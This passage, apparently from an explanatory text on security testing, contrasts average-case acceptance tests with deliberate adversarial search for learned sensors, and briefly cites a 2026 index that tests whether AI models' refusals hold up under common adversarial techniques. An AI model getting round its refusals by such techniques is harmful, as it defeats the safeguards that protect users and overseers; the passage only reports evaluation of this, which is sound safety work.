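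The average also suits acceptance tests. A buyer and a supplier need a test that both can repeat with about the same result, and they can't easily specify a red team's inventiveness in a contract. Passing such a test means the supplier has delivered and installed the sensor properly. If the contract also requires resistance to a deliberate search, it can specify the hours, the tools and the access, as the standards for safes do.

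An average is a reasonable way to shortlist products, provided that every product faces the same trials. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of this kind to help people choose between AI models. It combines four public evaluations with a test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A combined score can hide a serious weakness in one part, so a buyer worried about a particular adversary still needs the separate results.

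A learned sensor's average detection probability isn't enough to decide whether it can replace another layer of protection. If the site in the two-layer example removed its conventional sensor, its detection probability would drop from 0.99 to 0.90 by the average figures, but from 0.92 to 0.20 against the intruder with the chosen input.
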